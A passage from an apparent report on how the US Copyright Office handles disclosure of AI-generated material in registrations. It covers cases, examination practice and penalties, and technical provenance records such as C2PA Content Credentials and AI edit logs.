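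If a toy company later copied the picture on page 9, Lopez would have to show that the company had copied something she painted, and her registration would help only a little. The certificate would state that she changed one illustration, but not which page it was on or what she changed. The deposit would contain the repainted picture but not the original. A court would need the unedited image to separate her storm from the generated lighthouse, and the only copy may be on her computer. Jason Allen's examiner asked him for his unedited image before deciding what he had added. Lopez's examiner might see no reason to ask, since her application already excludes the generated artwork.

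### The legal basis

Bertin told the webinar audience that the duty to disclose AI-generated material was "nothing new". Applicants already had to exclude four kinds of material: anything previously published, previously registered, in the public domain or owned by someone else. Kasunic called AI-generated material a fifth category. Lopez fills in the same screen as an artist who bases a poster on the old illustrations from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, or a company that registers version 3.0 of a program containing code from versions 1.0 and 2.0.

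The practice is older than the present Copyright Act. In its January 2026 filing in Allen's case, the U.S. Copyright Office points to a form in use as early as 1909. The form had a space for "New Matter in This Version" and an instruction to describe it briefly if any substantial part of the work had been published before.

The Office argues that Congress wrote this practice into section 409 of the 1976 Act. For compilations and derivative works (works based on earlier ones, such as translations), clause 9 requires the applicant to identify any preexisting work and briefly describe the added material that the claim covers. Clause 10 is the catch-all that the Office relied on in 2023. According to the House of Representatives' report on the bill, this clause was meant to let the Register obtain "more specialized information".

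Clause 9 fits page 9 of Lopez's book, which she painted over an existing picture. It fits the children's author less well, because a couplet that AI supplied halfway through a poem was hardly a preexisting work. Clause 10 avoids this problem. The Office's 2026 filing cites both clauses, along with *Ashton v. United States Copyright Office* (2018), in which a federal court upheld the refusal of an application whose claimant would not remove an unprotectable claim in text. Allen's lawsuit may not test the disclaimer requirement much further, because, according to the Office, his motion mentions it only once and makes no real attempt to argue against it.

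The Office has good authority for asking, then, but the comparison with borrowed material is imperfect. The poster artist does not have to name the Oz book as her source or say which parts of the poster came from it. This does little harm, because anyone who needs to know can compare the poster with the old illustrations. Nobody can look up an original for Lopez's calm sea, so a general statement that was adequate for a public-domain illustration provides much less information about a generated one.

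### What the register leaves out

The public can search registrations online in the U.S. Copyright Office's Copyright Public Records System. An entry is a short catalog record with the title, registration number, names of the author and claimant, dates of creation and publication, and brief statements of what the claim covers and excludes. A reader could learn from Lopez's entry that she wrote the text, that AI generated artwork for the book, and that she changed one picture.

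The reader could not learn which image generator she used, what her prompts were, how many pictures she rejected or what she repainted. The entry would not date these steps either, because applicants give only the year they completed the work. In its final refusal, the Office told Allen that the disclaimer requirement "does not call for a detailed list of the tools used" or the "precise proportions" each tool had created. Kasunic also told the webinar audience that nobody would ever have to submit a spreadsheet of every use of AI. Bertin described the entry's purpose as "putting a flag on the registration", which courts, the public and the copyright owner could follow up if a dispute arose.

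Sometimes the entry does not mention AI at all. Bertin discussed a children's chapter book much like Lopez's, with human text and generated pictures. Its author could write "artwork generated by AI" under "Material Excluded", but she could also write "all artwork in the deposit" or just tick the box for 2D artwork. In another of the U.S. Copyright Office's examples, a textbook publisher ticks the boxes for photographs and artwork because it has licensed them from other people. A reader comparing the two entries could not tell which book has AI-generated pictures and which has licensed ones. The Office's written guidance of March 2023 recommends the words "generated by artificial intelligence", which produce a better record than the shortcuts Bertin allowed.

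Applicants may also lawfully avoid recording their use of AI by registering a version of the work made before they used it. Kasunic recommended this as "the cleanest claim in copyright". In one example, an applicant writes a memoir in Japanese and uses AI to translate it into English. Bertin said she should register the Japanese text, since the Office would probably refuse the translation if it learned how she had made it. A photographer can similarly register a photograph before altering it with AI, even if only the altered version will appear in public.

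This is sound advice for copyright owners because, as Kasunic explained, someone who unlawfully copies an AI translation also infringes the copyright in the original. But a person who wanted to know how the English memoir was produced would find an accurate registration of a book in Japanese, with no mention of AI.

The record can be fuller when an examiner gets involved. Allen's correspondence with the U.S. Copyright Office includes several letters about his method. The Office may also annotate a registration to clarify its scope if human and AI-generated material are mixed, as it did for Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma*. Such detail is recorded only if somebody asks for it, and Kasunic said in 2023 that the Office had handled the AI-related claims it had received in a "fairly routine manner".

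### Whether the form identifies a person

Many registrations do not identify a human being by name, even though copyright requires a human author. Under section 409, an applicant registering an anonymous or pseudonymous work gives the author's nationality or domicile instead of a name. Copyright in such a work ordinarily lasts for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first, so the Office does not need to know when the author died. The application must still name a claimant, but the claimant may be a company that bought the copyright.

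The register omits more people when a work is made for hire. In the textbook example, employees of a fictional publisher, the Danbury Press, wrote the text. If they wrote it as part of their jobs, the publisher's name goes in the author field. Thirty people might have worked on the book without being named in the register. If the hospital registered its leaflet as a work made for hire, neither the writer nor the department head would be named.

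Someone must certify every application. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) explains that this person confirms that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The certifier may be an authorized agent, such as the publisher's lawyer, who had no part in making the book and knows only what other people said about it.

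Even an application that names a real person as the author does not identify who used the AI system. Lopez would be listed as the author of the text and the repainting, but the form has no field for the person who typed the prompts, chose twelve pictures and discarded the rest. If a designer at her publisher had done all that, the entry would be the same. Someone trying to trace an AI output back to a human decision would want to know about that designer. The register names nobody for the generated pictures because copyright requires a human author, so the Office has no authorship to record for them.

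### How many applicants disclose AI

The number of disclosures has grown quickly from almost nothing. Kasunic said in June 2023 that the Office had received fewer than 100 claims for works it knew to contain AI-generated material. Its published counts of registrations since then are approximate:

| Date | Registrations involving AI-generated material |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Hundreds |
| January 2026 | Thousands |
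| April 21, 2026 | More than 6,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | More than 7,000 |

The April figure comes from *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026), and the May figure comes from Perlmutter's testimony. The May figure covers claims in which the applicant disclaimed the AI-generated material as the guidance requires.

These numbers are small compared with the whole register. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Facts at a Glance* lists 415,780 registrations of all kinds for the 2025 fiscal year. The 7,000 disclosures accumulated over about three years, but even if they had all come in that one year, they would have made up less than 2 percent of the total. The share of registered works that people made with some help from AI is almost certainly higher. Many of those people had nothing to disclose because they used AI only for ideas or minor corrections, or registered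 an earlier version. Others probably should have disclosed something but did not. The counts don't measure the size of either group.

Fear of refusal is not a good reason to leave AI use undisclosed if the human contribution is substantial. Kasunic said that disclosure only occasionally led to refusal and that most AI-related claims only needed a limitation. He said this when the Office had seen fewer than 100 such claims, and it has not published a refusal rate with its later totals.

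No one appears to have published a study of what applicants write in these disclaimers. Research on registrations has addressed related questions. Kluwer Copyright Blog looked at registrations of artistic works in the United States and Canada, because the stricter American policy might reduce US registrations as artists took up AI. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026) describes a study by the Office's economists of the socioeconomic characteristics of authors who register.

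Researchers should be able to study the disclaimers, since the catalog is searchable and the U.S. Copyright Office sells its records in bulk. They could count the entries that mention AI and sort them by type of work, year and wording. The search would miss applicants who used one of Bertin's shortcuts and excluded "all artwork in the deposit".

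## How the statement is checked and what happens if it is false

The disclaimers in the register are the applicants' own statements, and the Copyright Office does not usually investigate them. According to Chauvet and Mottahed, it generally accepts the facts in an application unless they are implausible or conflict with the rest of the filing, the Office's records or something already publicly known.

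The U.S. Copyright Office could hardly do otherwise, since it now makes about 1,700 registrations every working day. Robert Kasunic said in a 2023 Office webinar that the Office examines more claims in a day than the federal courts review in a year.

### How an examiner reads a claim

The examiner reviews the application, the deposit and any correspondence with the applicant. Under section 410 of the Copyright Act, the Office must register a claim if the deposit contains copyrightable material and the application meets the other legal requirements, and must refuse it otherwise. *Examining Copyright* (2024), a history of the practice, calls examination "as old as the Republic", despite Justice Miller's remark in *Burrow-Giles* that the copyright system had no provision for examining originality in advance.

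According to Kasunic, an examiner reviewing a work that contains AI-generated material first asks whether a human created any of it, then whether the human part can be distinguished from the rest, and only then whether that part is creative enough for copyright. Similarly, examiners separate a lamp's decoration from the working lamp before they judge the decoration.

The examiner can often answer all three questions from the application. If an author claims the text of a picture book and excludes "artwork generated by AI", the examiner needs to know little else. If something in the filing is inconsistent, the examiner writes to the applicant.

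A lawsuit unrelated to AI, over drawings for the mobile game *Melon Sandbox*, illustrates this correspondence. In June 2023 the company Iviliia applied to register four pictures, including "apple hero" and "corn hero". The application stated that the artist had transferred the rights to Iviliia by written agreement, but a comment in it referred to "the author's copyrights". An examiner noticed the conflict and emailed the same day to ask whether the artist was an employee or a freelancer. Three weeks later the applicant replied that the artist was a freelancer who had transferred the rights in writing, and the Office registered the pictures.

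The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) later described this exchange to the court and did not mention asking to see the agreement. It said that Iviliia's next applications referred to the "owner's copyrights" instead, so the examiner did not need to ask again. Another company, Ducky, now alleges that Iviliia never owned any rights in the pictures.

The examiner in that case noticed that two phrases in the application were inconsistent. A false statement consistent with the rest of the application would have passed, and an examiner has no inconsistency to notice when an applicant leaves AI out of every field.

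Questions about AI therefore tend to start with something the applicant wrote, such as the name of an AI system in the author field, the title or the acknowledgments. Sometimes they start with outside news, as they did in two cases where the Office did not discover the AI use by looking at the pictures. Press coverage revealed that Jason Allen had used Midjourney, and Kristina Kashtanova announced on social media that the Office had registered AI artwork.

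An examiner who does ask questions can be thorough. Allen's examiner asked for his prompts, which he withheld, and also for a description of how he had used Midjourney, the image he had accepted from it, his edited version and an account of his edits.

All of this evidence comes from the applicant. An examiner can compare two images but cannot tell from them whether the first is what the software produced, or whether a person or another program made the changes.

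### *A Single Piece of American Cheese*

Kent Keirsey overcame a refusal to register his picture *A Single Piece of American Cheese* by supplying a recording of it being made. He made it with AI image software sold by Invoke, where he is chief executive.

Patry (2025), in *Cheese and AI*, describes the steps, drawing on a 17-page report by the company. Keirsey first prompted the model for fractured glass, faces in the facets and "spaghetti noodle hair". The model generated three images. He chose one, put it on a digital canvas and enlarged it. He then used inpainting, in which the user marks part of a picture and the model regenerates only that part. Invoke counts more than 35 rounds of inpainting over ten minutes, while PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) puts the number at roughly 35. These rounds added the third eye, the cheese, an upper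 body and internal organs. Keirsey chose where each change would go and picked from several versions of it.

Invoke applied for registration in August 2024, and the Office refused because the picture lacked "the human authorship necessary to support a copyright claim". Invoke then sent more evidence, including a time-lapse video of the picture's creation and an explanation of Keirsey's part in it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025), which relies on reporting by CNET. The Office registered the picture on January 30, 2025. Invoke is the author, as Keirsey's employer.

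The deposit had not changed between the refusal and the registration, so the Office presumably reversed its decision because of the new evidence about the process. Patry, who thought the changes to the picture were slight, also concludes that the Office changed its mind because Invoke could demonstrate the creative choices behind them. Invoke claims to have recorded "every decision, direction and use" of its software's features. Such a recording is still the applicant's own evidence, but an examiner can check the written account against it.

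In its registration, Invoke (2025) claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted pieces, not the pieces themselves. This follows from the Office's rules, though a reader of ChatGPT Is Eating the World found it absurd that the placement of the cheese on the head counts as human artistry while the cheese itself belongs to nobody. Someone who copied only the slice of cheese would not be copying anything Invoke claimed, but someone who reproduced the whole face with everything in the same place probably would be.

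The case partly answers whether a change can count as a person's own when that person only asked for it. The Office gave Keirsey credit for choosing where the changes went and which versions to keep, but not for how they look. ChatGPT Is Eating the World objects that the Office's line between "prompts alone" and prompts applied to one region is artificial, because inpainting uses prompts too. But inpainting differs in that it leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, so Keirsey's choices accumulated in the final image, while Allen's apparently did not.

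The case is a weaker precedent than Invoke's announcement of a "landmark ruling" suggests. It was an ordinary registration decision with no opponent, and a court could disagree with it. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025), in a Harvard law journal, describes the case as much as an advertisement as a legal development. Invoke set out to find the "floor" for protection and had its own software and lawyers to help. Patry expects that few other applicants will have the same resources. An illustrator who decides to register a picture a year after making it cannot go back and film the process.

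### Correcting the record

An applicant who failed to disclose AI-generated material can usually correct the record. If the application is still pending, the applicant contacts the Office's Public Information Office, whose staff add a note for the examiner. If the Office has already registered the work, the applicant files a supplementary registration to correct or add to the earlier one, describing the human contribution and disclaiming the AI-generated material. If enough human authorship remains, the Office then issues a new certificate containing the disclaimer.

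The Office has been inconsistent about whether owners of older registrations need to correct them. Its March 2023 guidance told owners to check their applications and correct any omission "so that the registration remains effective". Those who failed to do so risked losing its benefits. Chauvet and Mottahed read this as a retroactive duty. Three months later, Kasunic said the Office did not require the correction for works submitted before March 16, 2023, and was not generally reopening old registrations. He called the correction a judgment for the owner, particularly one about to go to court.

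### Cancellation

The U.S. Copyright Office can cancel a registration on its own initiative if it finds that the work is not copyrightable. It warned in its 2023 guidance that it may also cancel a registration if the applicant omitted information essential to its decision or gave questionable information.

*Zarya of the Dawn* is the known example involving AI. The Office gave Kashtanova a chance to show why the registration should stand, then replaced it with a narrower one. This was roughly the registration that full disclosure would have produced, so cancellation on these terms corrects the record but does little to punish the omission.

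According to its manual, the Office "generally will not entertain" cancellation requests from anyone except the claimant. A rival publisher with proof that a registered illustration came straight from an image generator therefore cannot expect the Office to act on a complaint. If the rival is already in a dispute with the claimant, it can ask a court to declare the copyright invalid. Chauvet and Mottahed cite a 2021 case, *Digi Fama LLC v. SnapNHD, LLC*, in which a court allowed such a claim to proceed.

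### Section 411(b) and *Unicolors*

A registration that contains a mistake can normally still support a lawsuit. Section 411(b) of the Copyright Act makes an exception when the applicant included information knowing it was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused registration had it known the truth.

The Supreme Court explained the first condition in *Unicolors, Inc. v. H&M Hennes & Mauritz, L.P.* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric design company, had registered 31 designs in one application, which the rules allowed only if it had published them together, but it had reserved some for particular customers. Unicolors sued H&M for copying a design, and H&M argued that this error made the registration invalid. The Court held that a mistake about the law excuses an applicant just as a mistake about the facts does. The condition is met only if the applicant actually knew that the information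 was wrong, and it is not enough that a careful applicant would have known.

This protects people who have never heard of the disclosure rule. Kasunic thought a court would be unlikely to find a knowing inaccuracy in any application filed before the March 16, 2023 guidance. For later applications, a court would have to decide whether the applicant knew about the duty or was "willfully blind" to it, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out.

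The standard may also protect organizations that don't ask many questions. If a publisher registers a book without knowing that a freelance illustrator used an image generator, its statement is false but not knowingly so. A publisher that asked and ignored the answer would not have this defense. The doctrine of willful blindness limits this protection, but willful blindness is harder to prove than actual knowledge.

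On the second condition, the court must ask the Register of Copyrights for advice. In the *Melon Sandbox* case, the court sent the Copyright Office eight statements in June 2025 and asked whether any of them would have led it to refuse Iviliia's 22 registrations. The Office replied about three months later, without taking a position on whether the statements were true. It said it would have refused to register any picture to Iviliia if Iviliia had owned less than all the rights in it on the day the application arrived. It also said that four of the statements, including one about Iviliia's licensing deals, would have made no difference.

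Such referrals continue in ordinary copyright disputes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2026) concerns a twenty-page brochure for a sunroom builder, in a case that began in 2020.

The Office's advice about undisclosed AI is harder to predict. Suppose Maria Lopez, the author of the picture book about the lighthouse keeper's cat, had claimed all the artwork and excluded nothing. She sues a toy company, which finds out that she used an image generator. The Office could advise that it would have refused the application as she wrote it. Lopez would reply that an examiner who knew the truth would have asked her for a disclaimer, and she would have agreed.

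The Copyright Office's past positions favor the toy company. In Allen's case, it refused to register a claim to the whole picture, although it first offered him the chance to narrow the claim. The Office also cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf, Inc.* (2023), in which a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material someone else had created. If courts treated a machine's contribution like another person's, Lopez would lose her registration.

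She would keep her copyright in the text, but she would have to register again before she could sue, and the new registration would usually come too late for statutory damages or legal fees in the dispute with the toy company. She would have risked her ability to enforce that copyright by claiming pictures that copyright did not cover.

### What a surviving registration is worth

Lopez might keep her registration because she honestly did not know the rule, but it would still not give her rights in the generated pictures. Kasunic said that undisclosed AI-generated material does not benefit from the presumption of validity just because the certificate survived a challenge under section 411(b).

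A defendant can attack that presumption with evidence that no examiner sees. National Law Review's *Who Owns AI-Generated Content?* (2026) lists public statements, metadata, source files, version histories and prompt logs. Much of this would come out in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. The owner may then have to prove which parts of the work a person made. The article advises businesses to keep drafts, edits and records of who selected or revised the AI output.

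Discovery is a much more thorough check than examination, but it happens only after someone has sued. The examiner asks for a sentence or two and usually believes it. In discovery, the defendant's lawyers can ask for the hard drive, and they have a good reason to read what is on it.

### The criminal provision

It is also a crime under section 506(e) to knowingly make a false representation of a material fact in an application, or in a written statement filed in connection with one. Such statements probably include answers to an examiner's emails. The maximum penalty is a fine of $2,500.

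Unlike section 411(b), this provision applies to people who never go to court to enforce their copyright. But prosecutors would have to learn of the false statement and prove that the applicant knew it was false, and the fine would be smaller than the cost of the investigation. No prosecution over undisclosed AI use appears to have been reported.

### AI as a defense in court

No court appears to have thrown out a registration in 2025 or 2026 because its owner had hidden the use of AI. The closest decision concerns a photograph that nobody claimed was made with AI.

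Nick Vedros, a commercial photographer, sued Sterling Group of the Twin Tiers for using his photograph of a dog. The defense argued that AI could have generated the image. Chief Judge Matthew Brann of the federal court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania rejected the argument and ruled for Vedros. He wrote that accepting it "would destroy the foundations of copyright law", as quoted in PetaPixel's *‘AI Could Have Made It,’ Blogger Claims After Photographer Sues* (2026). Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* describes the decision as the first its writer could find on the point.

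The ruling is right, since almost any photograph could now have come from an image generator. Under it, a defendant needs evidence of actual AI use, not just suspicion. Honest photographers therefore don't have to prove that they didn't use AI, but a dishonest registration stands until someone finds evidence such as a prompt log.

### Who has a reason to disclose

Chauvet and Mottahed argue that truthfulness is in the applicant's interest, and for someone like Lopez, they are right. She gives up no rights by disclosing the generated pictures, because copyright does not cover them whatever her certificate states. If she doesn't disclose them, she could lose the use of her registration when she most needs it.

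The rule gives the weakest reason to be honest to the people whose work contains the least human authorship. If someone discloses that a work is almost entirely AI-generated, the Office will probably refuse the claim. If they leave out the AI, the Office will probably issue a certificate. The worst likely outcome of a later challenge is losing a registration that an honest application would not have produced. A fine is also possible, but it is unlikely and would be small.

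The Copyright Office knew that Ankit Sahni had used an AI app to make *SURYAST*, and it refused to register the picture. Someone who had submitted the same picture as ordinary digital art might have received a certificate within months. On May 8, 2026, a company named after the picture sued in California, arguing that the Office had applied a blanket rule without considering the facts. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) suggests that his case may be stronger than Allen's, partly because it is unclear what the Office would want him to disclaim.

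A false certificate can also be useful outside court. Ducky alleges that Iviliia used its registrations to extract settlements and licensing fees from other companies, and to ask Apple and Google to remove *Melon Sandbox* from their app stores. If that is true, Iviliia profited from the certificates without having to prove ownership in court. Someone who registered AI-generated pictures without disclosing the use of AI could likewise demand settlements or fees from people who would rather pay than hire a lawyer.

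The risk of exposure therefore falls mainly on owners who sue, or who press their claims hard enough that an opponent sues them, and these owners are a small minority of the people who register.

### Asking for more proof

Chinese courts have gone further in demanding records from people who claim copyright in AI-generated pictures. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the plaintiff, Li, had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li gave the Beijing Internet Court the prompts and settings and showed how changing them had changed the picture. The court accepted these as evidence of Li's own aesthetic choices, held that Li was the author, and ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to pay Li 500 yuan (about $70).

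The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register the same picture, because it does not treat choosing prompts and settings as authorship. The Beijing court took a broader view of what counts as human creation, but it had seen the details of the process when it decided.

In 2025 the same court rejected another user's claim for lack of such details. The user had not kept the original records of how the picture was made and offered a later re-creation, which the court did not accept as proof of the original creative process. Keirsey's recording would probably have met that standard, but Allen's general description of his prompts probably would not have.

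Under the two Chinese decisions, the records are part of the claimant's case from the start, while an American owner may never have to produce them. But a Chinese court, like an American one, looks at the records only when there is a lawsuit.

South Korea has kept closer to the American model. A 2025 registration guide from its culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission excludes output that results from prompts alone. People can register what they creatively added to AI output, or their creative selection and arrangement of it. Korean law punishes false registration much more harshly than American law does, with a maximum of three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The heavier penalty gives applicants a stronger reason to tell the truth, but it does not make false statements easier to detect.

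## How technical records capture human and AI steps

Kent Keirsey's company could show the Copyright Office a video of his picture being made, but the user who lost in the Beijing Internet Court in 2025 had only a re-creation made afterward.

Memory is a poor substitute for a record of which steps were human and which were AI. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) cites research in which people misremembered, after one week, whether ideas and text had come from them or from an AI system. Their accuracy fell most when they had mixed their own work with the system's, which is when an applicant for registration most needs to remember correctly.

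The finished work also reveals little about how it was made. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that if a person and an AI system could both have produced a text, no detector can be certain from the text alone which of them did. A better detector makes fewer mistakes but cannot recover information that the text doesn't contain. Anyone who wants a reliable history of a work therefore has to record it while the work is being made.

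### Building a process log

Suppose Maria Lopez had made page 9 of her picture book entirely on her computer. She asks an image generator for a lighthouse keeper's cat beside a calm sea, gets four pictures and picks the third. She opens it in a painting program, replaces the sea and sky with a storm, and exports the page for the printer.

Software that logs this work has to capture each event as it happens, such as Lopez submitting a prompt or saving a file. It ties the event to a person or a system, usually through the logged-in account, and links it to the exact version of the file that changed.

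Programs commonly identify a version of a file by its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so nobody can later pass off another picture as the one in the log.

The software also records the time. Because users can change their own computer's clock, a more secure system has an outside service, a time-stamping authority, confirm that the file and its record existed at that moment. The software can then sign the entry with a secret cryptographic key so that others can detect later changes. It stores the signed or unsigned entry in the picture file or elsewhere.

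Lopez's log might look like this, with short codes in place of the hashes:

| Time | Who or what acted | Event | Started from | Produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Lopez | Entered a prompt asking for the cat and a calm sea | – | P1 |
| 10:03 | Image generator | Generated four pictures | P1 | A1, A2, A3, A4 |
| 10:06 | Lopez | Chose the third picture | A1, A2, A3, A4 | – |
| 10:50 | Lopez, in a painting program | Repainted the background as a storm | A3 | B1 |
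| 10:55 | Painting program, on Lopez's command | Exported the page for printing | B1 | C1 |

This log contains what the registration form leaves out. A court could compare A3 with B1 to see which parts Lopez painted. Lopez would have to keep the pictures as well as the table, because a hash can confirm that a file is the right one but can't re-create a lost one.

Her choice of A3 is the easiest event to miss because choosing a picture does not change any file. She gets no authorship credit for it, but it determined which of the four cats went into the book.

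### The PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general model for such records, called PROV. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) describes PROV's three basic categories. Entities are things with a history, such as prompts and pictures. Activities are what happens to them, such as generating or repainting. Agents are the people, organizations or programs involved.

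In PROV terms, A3 and B1 in Lopez's log are entities, the repainting is an activity and Lopez is an agent. Each activity uses some entities and produces others, so a reader can start from the exported page and work back to the prompt. The image generator can be an agent too, but that label only describes its part in the process and does not make it legally responsible.

PROV is general enough to describe a weather forecast or a pharmaceutical trial, and Xexéo points out that it therefore has no categories specific to writing. It classes both correcting a comma and generating a chapter as activities, so the people who design a log have to add categories that distinguish the two.

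Xexéo proposes several, including a scale for how well someone could reconstruct the process:

- T0: no record exists.
- T1: the author kept informal notes.
- T2: some prompts or excerpts are available.
- T3: full logs, the identity of the AI model and intermediate versions are available.
- T4: other people can independently verify the history, for example through signed metadata.

Lopez's log would reach T3 if she also kept the files, the name and version of the image model, and the relevant settings. Xexéo rates his own article, which he wrote with AI, at only T2. He also warns against confusing traceability with truth, since an author can keep complete logs of a text full of errors.

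### Content Credentials

Content Credentials is a standard format for signed records for media files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body under the Linux Foundation, maintains it. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the current version is 2.4, and it covers common image, video, audio, PDF and office document formats.

Each record is a signed manifest with three parts: assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions are individual statements about the file, such as when a program created it. The claim ties the assertions together, and the signature lets others detect tampering with the claim. Every manifest must include a hash of the file's contents, so changing the contents without updating the manifest makes the manifest invalid. It must also include a list of actions that starts with either "created" or "opened".

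C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives developers of AI tools examples of what to record. If both of Lopez's programs followed these examples, the final file would contain a manifest from each. The image generator's manifest would list a "created" action with the time, the generator's name and a label for AI-generated media. The painting program's manifest would list an "opened" action that refers to the generated picture by its hash, then an "edited" action with a label for human edits.

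These source-type labels come from the International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for the news industry:

| Label | Use |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Media that an AI model created entirely, without existing media as a main input |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Media that someone corrected, enhanced or added to with generative AI |
| compositeSynthetic | A mix of several elements, at least one of them AI-generated |
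| humanEdits | Content or changes by a person |

A label gives the kind of change but not its extent. Lopez would get "humanEdits" both for repainting the whole sea and for straightening one whisker. A program can be more precise by recording the coordinates of the area that changed. In one of C2PA's examples, a manifest marks a 415 by 390 pixel rectangle where generative AI removed a tree from an image's background. The Copyright Office doesn't ask for this much detail. In a PDF, a program can mark the individual paragraphs that an AI writing assistant generated.

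The manifest can also hold a "generation recipe", C2PA's term for the prompt, any reference pictures, and settings such as the random seed, which determines the noise an image generator starts from. Another optional field gives the level of human oversight. C2PA's example value, "prompt_guided", is a broad category rather than a numerical score for the human contribution.

None of C2PA's examples records a choice among several outputs. Developers can add their own fields, so an image generator could record that Lopez passed over A1, A2 and A4. Otherwise her exported file would probably contain only A3's history, and a reader could not tell whether she had picked it from four pictures or accepted the only one she got.

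### Who signs and what the signature guarantees

The application, service or device that created or changed a file typically signs its manifest, according to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, so Lopez would not sign either manifest herself. The signer uses a digital certificate, the same technology web browsers use to check a site's identity.

In verification tools, a manifest is "valid" if neither it nor the file has changed since signing, and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's Trust List. C2PA runs a program that assesses whether products follow the standard and meet its security requirements. By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed.

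Neither result means that the history is true. C2PA (2025) states that Content Credentials do not show whether provenance information is true, only whether it is well-formed, untampered with and from a known signer. This is still useful because, if the image generator's signed manifest labels a picture as AI-generated, Lopez cannot change the label without invalidating the signature.

The standard also separates "created" assertions, which the signer makes, from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere and which the signer does not vouch for. If Lopez typed in a note saying that she had painted the storm from life, her painting program could include it as a gathered assertion.

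The "humanEdits" label needs some caution, even though it can come from the signer. A painting program can detect brushstrokes, but it usually can't identify who made them, and it may not even be able to detect whether an AI agent was operating the mouse.

A person can be named in the manifest through an identity assertion. C2PA recommends a format from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). The person, or someone acting for them, uses a digital credential to sign a list of assertions and the file's hash. According to CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), this signature generally means that the named person authorized the work or took an active part in producing it, but not that they own it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports that version 1.2 of the format has since been released.

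Authorizing a work is different from producing it. If the hospital used identity assertions for its medicine leaflet, the writer who rewrote half the text and the department head who approved the leaflet could both sign. A reader would have to check which assertions each signature covers to tell what each person did.

The name is also only as reliable as the identity check behind it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions* lists five kinds of evidence: a government-issued document examined by a provider, confirmed membership in an organization, and proof that the person controls a website, a social media account or a cryptocurrency wallet. A social media account may reveal only a nickname, so it can identify a person less precisely than a passport does.

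The format allows the named party to be a person, an organization or software. Publishers can also remove names. In one of the working group's examples, an advertising agency records the designer responsible for a shoe campaign, then deletes the designer's name before publication and leaves only the brand's. The public record then omits the designer, as the copyright register omits the employees behind a work made for hire. In another example, a human rights organization removes the name of the person who filmed violence at a protest, for safety reasons.

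### Logs for text

Version histories are the simplest logs for text. An online word processor saves earlier versions of a document, and so does Git, the system most programmers use to manage changes to their code. Comparing two versions shows which words changed, but not whether the writer typed a new paragraph or pasted it from a chatbot.

Keystroke-based tools can often distinguish text a person wrote from text an AI generated. Researchers have long used one such tool, Inputlog, to study how people write and revise. Xiao describes more recent tools for people who write with AI. Grammarly Authorship separates typed, pasted and AI-assisted text within the applications it supports, and it can replay the writing session. Humanly packages sessions into writing certificates. But if someone reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and types it out, a keystroke log will probably record every word as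 typed.

Xiao's own system, Reactant, released in September 2026, links each request to the words it changed. The author writes an instruction, such as a tag asking for a shorter version, inside the document next to the passage it concerns. An AI agent such as Claude Code or Codex then carries it out. For every request, Reactant saves the exact instruction, the text before and after the change, and available details about the agent, such as the model's name.

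The agent also has to report how it changed the text. Xiao gives the example of a request to proofread "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday." The agent reports that it turned "recieved" into "received", added "the" before "report" and deleted the extra "the" before "editor". Reactant checks this report against the saved versions and rejects it if the changes would not produce the new text. Reactant can trace a word through many revisions by chaining the reports together.

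Comparing the saved versions would not show whether an agent corrected a word or deleted it and independently wrote a replacement, since both could leave exactly the same text. Reactant therefore relies on the agent's report to distinguish them. Xiao cautions that "verified" means only that the report is consistent with the saved text. The check can't establish that the agent understood the request or that one word developed from another.

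Xiao used Reactant to write the article about it, so the article's history is available as an example. A reader can trace the phrase "faster editing" to a request in which Xiao asked the agent to leave out another paper's name and say how the point agreed with earlier findings. In earlier requests, Xiao had asked for the argument itself, added a citation and then replaced it with a better one.

The recorded history of the article's introduction has 62 versions. One is the starting text, 38 resulted from requests to AI agents, and 23 resulted from changes made outside Reactant, which the system marks as "unbound". The log does not show whether Xiao typed those 23 changes or copied them from somewhere else. It therefore records the AI's edits in more detail than the human's, although a copyright claimant needs more detail about the human's.

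Three of Xiao's colleagues used Reactant for more than four months, each making at least 100 requests. One was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student and traced it to an overly vague instruction the student had given an agent. The agent had also changed another file. All three were experienced academics, and Xiao did not formally compare Reactant with other tools, so their reports show that this kind of log can be useful but not that it works better than the alternatives.

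### Logs for code

Programmers who use Git save their work as a series of commits, each a set of changes with the author's name, a date and a short message. Some AI coding tools record more. Claude Code, for instance, saves copies of the files alongside the user's prompts. But if a single prompt asks for three different things, the record has one entry for all of them.

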